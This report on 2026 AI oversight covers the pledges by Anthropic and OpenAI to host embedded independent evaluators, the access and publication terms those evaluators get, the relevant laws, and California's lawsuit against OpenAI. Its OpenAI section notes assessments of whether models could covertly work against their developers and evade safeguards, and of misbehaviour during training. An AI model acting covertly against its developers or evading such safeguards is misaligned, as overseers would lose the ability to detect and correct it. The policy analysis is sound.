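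After the July attack, OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigate. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

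### The pledges to host embedded evaluators

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge. Later that month, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (xAI) and Nvidia signed a document at the White House committing to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

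The White House wording is much looser than the two chief executives' pledges. It does not mention employee-level access, and because of the "or", a company could keep the promise either by hiring an auditor to check its paperwork or by having a laboratory test its models.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic has given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to these redactions without revealing the withheld text. Reuters reported these terms on 15 October in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

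Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. METR's final terms still come close to those recommended in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which would give evaluators editorial control and developers narrow redaction rights. The paper also recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter.

METR could publish a harsh review about misalignment, but Anthropic's other partners have weaker rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the first need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report, so a harsh review could stay private for now. Reuters reports that Anthropic will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

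Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator, Accenture's AI business Faculty, was a commercial partner. Faculty is to lead the work, and Anthropic will pay for it directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

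Anthropic's own criteria, as described in Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, rule out shareholdings and financial or operational dependence. Accenture could probably afford to lose Anthropic as a client, so it might well pass a test of dependence. The open letter's test is stricter, because a company that sells services together with Anthropic has a reason to protect Anthropic's reputation even if it doesn't need the income.

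#### OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The terms below come from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes OpenAI's and Apollo Research's announcements at length.

| Assessor | Task | Time | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
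| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | — | — |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for misaligned behaviour | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | No public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs by studying the inside of the model | — | Some findings, though OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

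In the report's categories, METR acts mainly as an external evaluator. Apollo and Transluce are closer to risk reviewers, because they examine claims and tests that OpenAI's safety case depends on. Goodfire's work looks more like technical help for OpenAI than an assessment of it, although OpenAI presents all four as independent.

None of the four is a compliance auditor. As thezvi objects, nobody in the programme is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Anthropic's agreement lets METR report on company practices, so METR can at least point out a broken promise, though it has no duty to audit every promise.

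The access is also more limited than an employee's. OpenAI offers "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code and training data. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can choose which staff Apollo speaks to and can withhold information for security reasons or to protect intellectual property, and that Transluce may see only material and researchers approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than the one METR had proposed.

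Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This condition protects OpenAI from one employee's mistake, but it could also keep Apollo from reporting that a test was cut short, since often only an employee knows this.

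Staff may also be reluctant to talk to outside assessors. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, remaining employees have reason to be careful. SB 53's whistleblower provision protects reports to the attorney general but does not appear to protect conversations with evaluators.

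ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and expects further embedded work. Starting with a pilot is sensible because the companies have little experience with outsiders who can read internal records. But Altman pledged employee-level access, and by early December OpenAI had not announced when it would provide this.

### Which of this the law requires

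The embedded arrangements are voluntary. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires them, the EU Code does not mention them, and the White House document has no legal force. A pledge would become enforceable under the state laws if the developer wrote it into its frontier AI framework. The only sentence on this in OpenAI's framework begins "We may", so ending the programme early would not breach the framework.

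Some legal duties apply after the work is done. If an embedded assessor evaluates a model that the developer then releases, the developer must include that work when it summarises how third-party evaluators were involved. In the EU, the Model Report must include all results relevant to a systemic risk. The developer must also describe the arrangement truthfully. For example, OpenAI's phrase "some of the same internal resources" is accurate, but "employee-level access" would not have been.

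The voluntary work does not replace the tests the Code requires. OpenAI's four assignments all concern misaligned models, a risk that falls under loss of control. They do not cover biological weapons, ordinary cyber misuse or harmful manipulation, so OpenAI still needs other external evaluators for those risks before it releases a new flagship model in the EU.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office's August 2026 requests for information on external evaluations appear to be the only formal enforcement step aimed at external assessment. The Commission has not announced any findings or fines as a result, and the companies' answers are not public.

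California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July attack and other incidents, but under different laws. The two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its development and testing, and seeks court orders, the surrender of profits and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. News accounts of the suit mention no allegation that OpenAI failed to use outside assessors or misdescribed their work.

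The suit still matters for disclosures about assessors because it shows that the attorney general can challenge a company's safety statements without relying on SB 53. An exaggerated account of outside testing could therefore also lead to a claim under the older unfair competition law. OpenAI's spokesperson has already cited outside work in the company's defence, listing the publication of "detailed technical and independent reports" among its responses to the attack, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.
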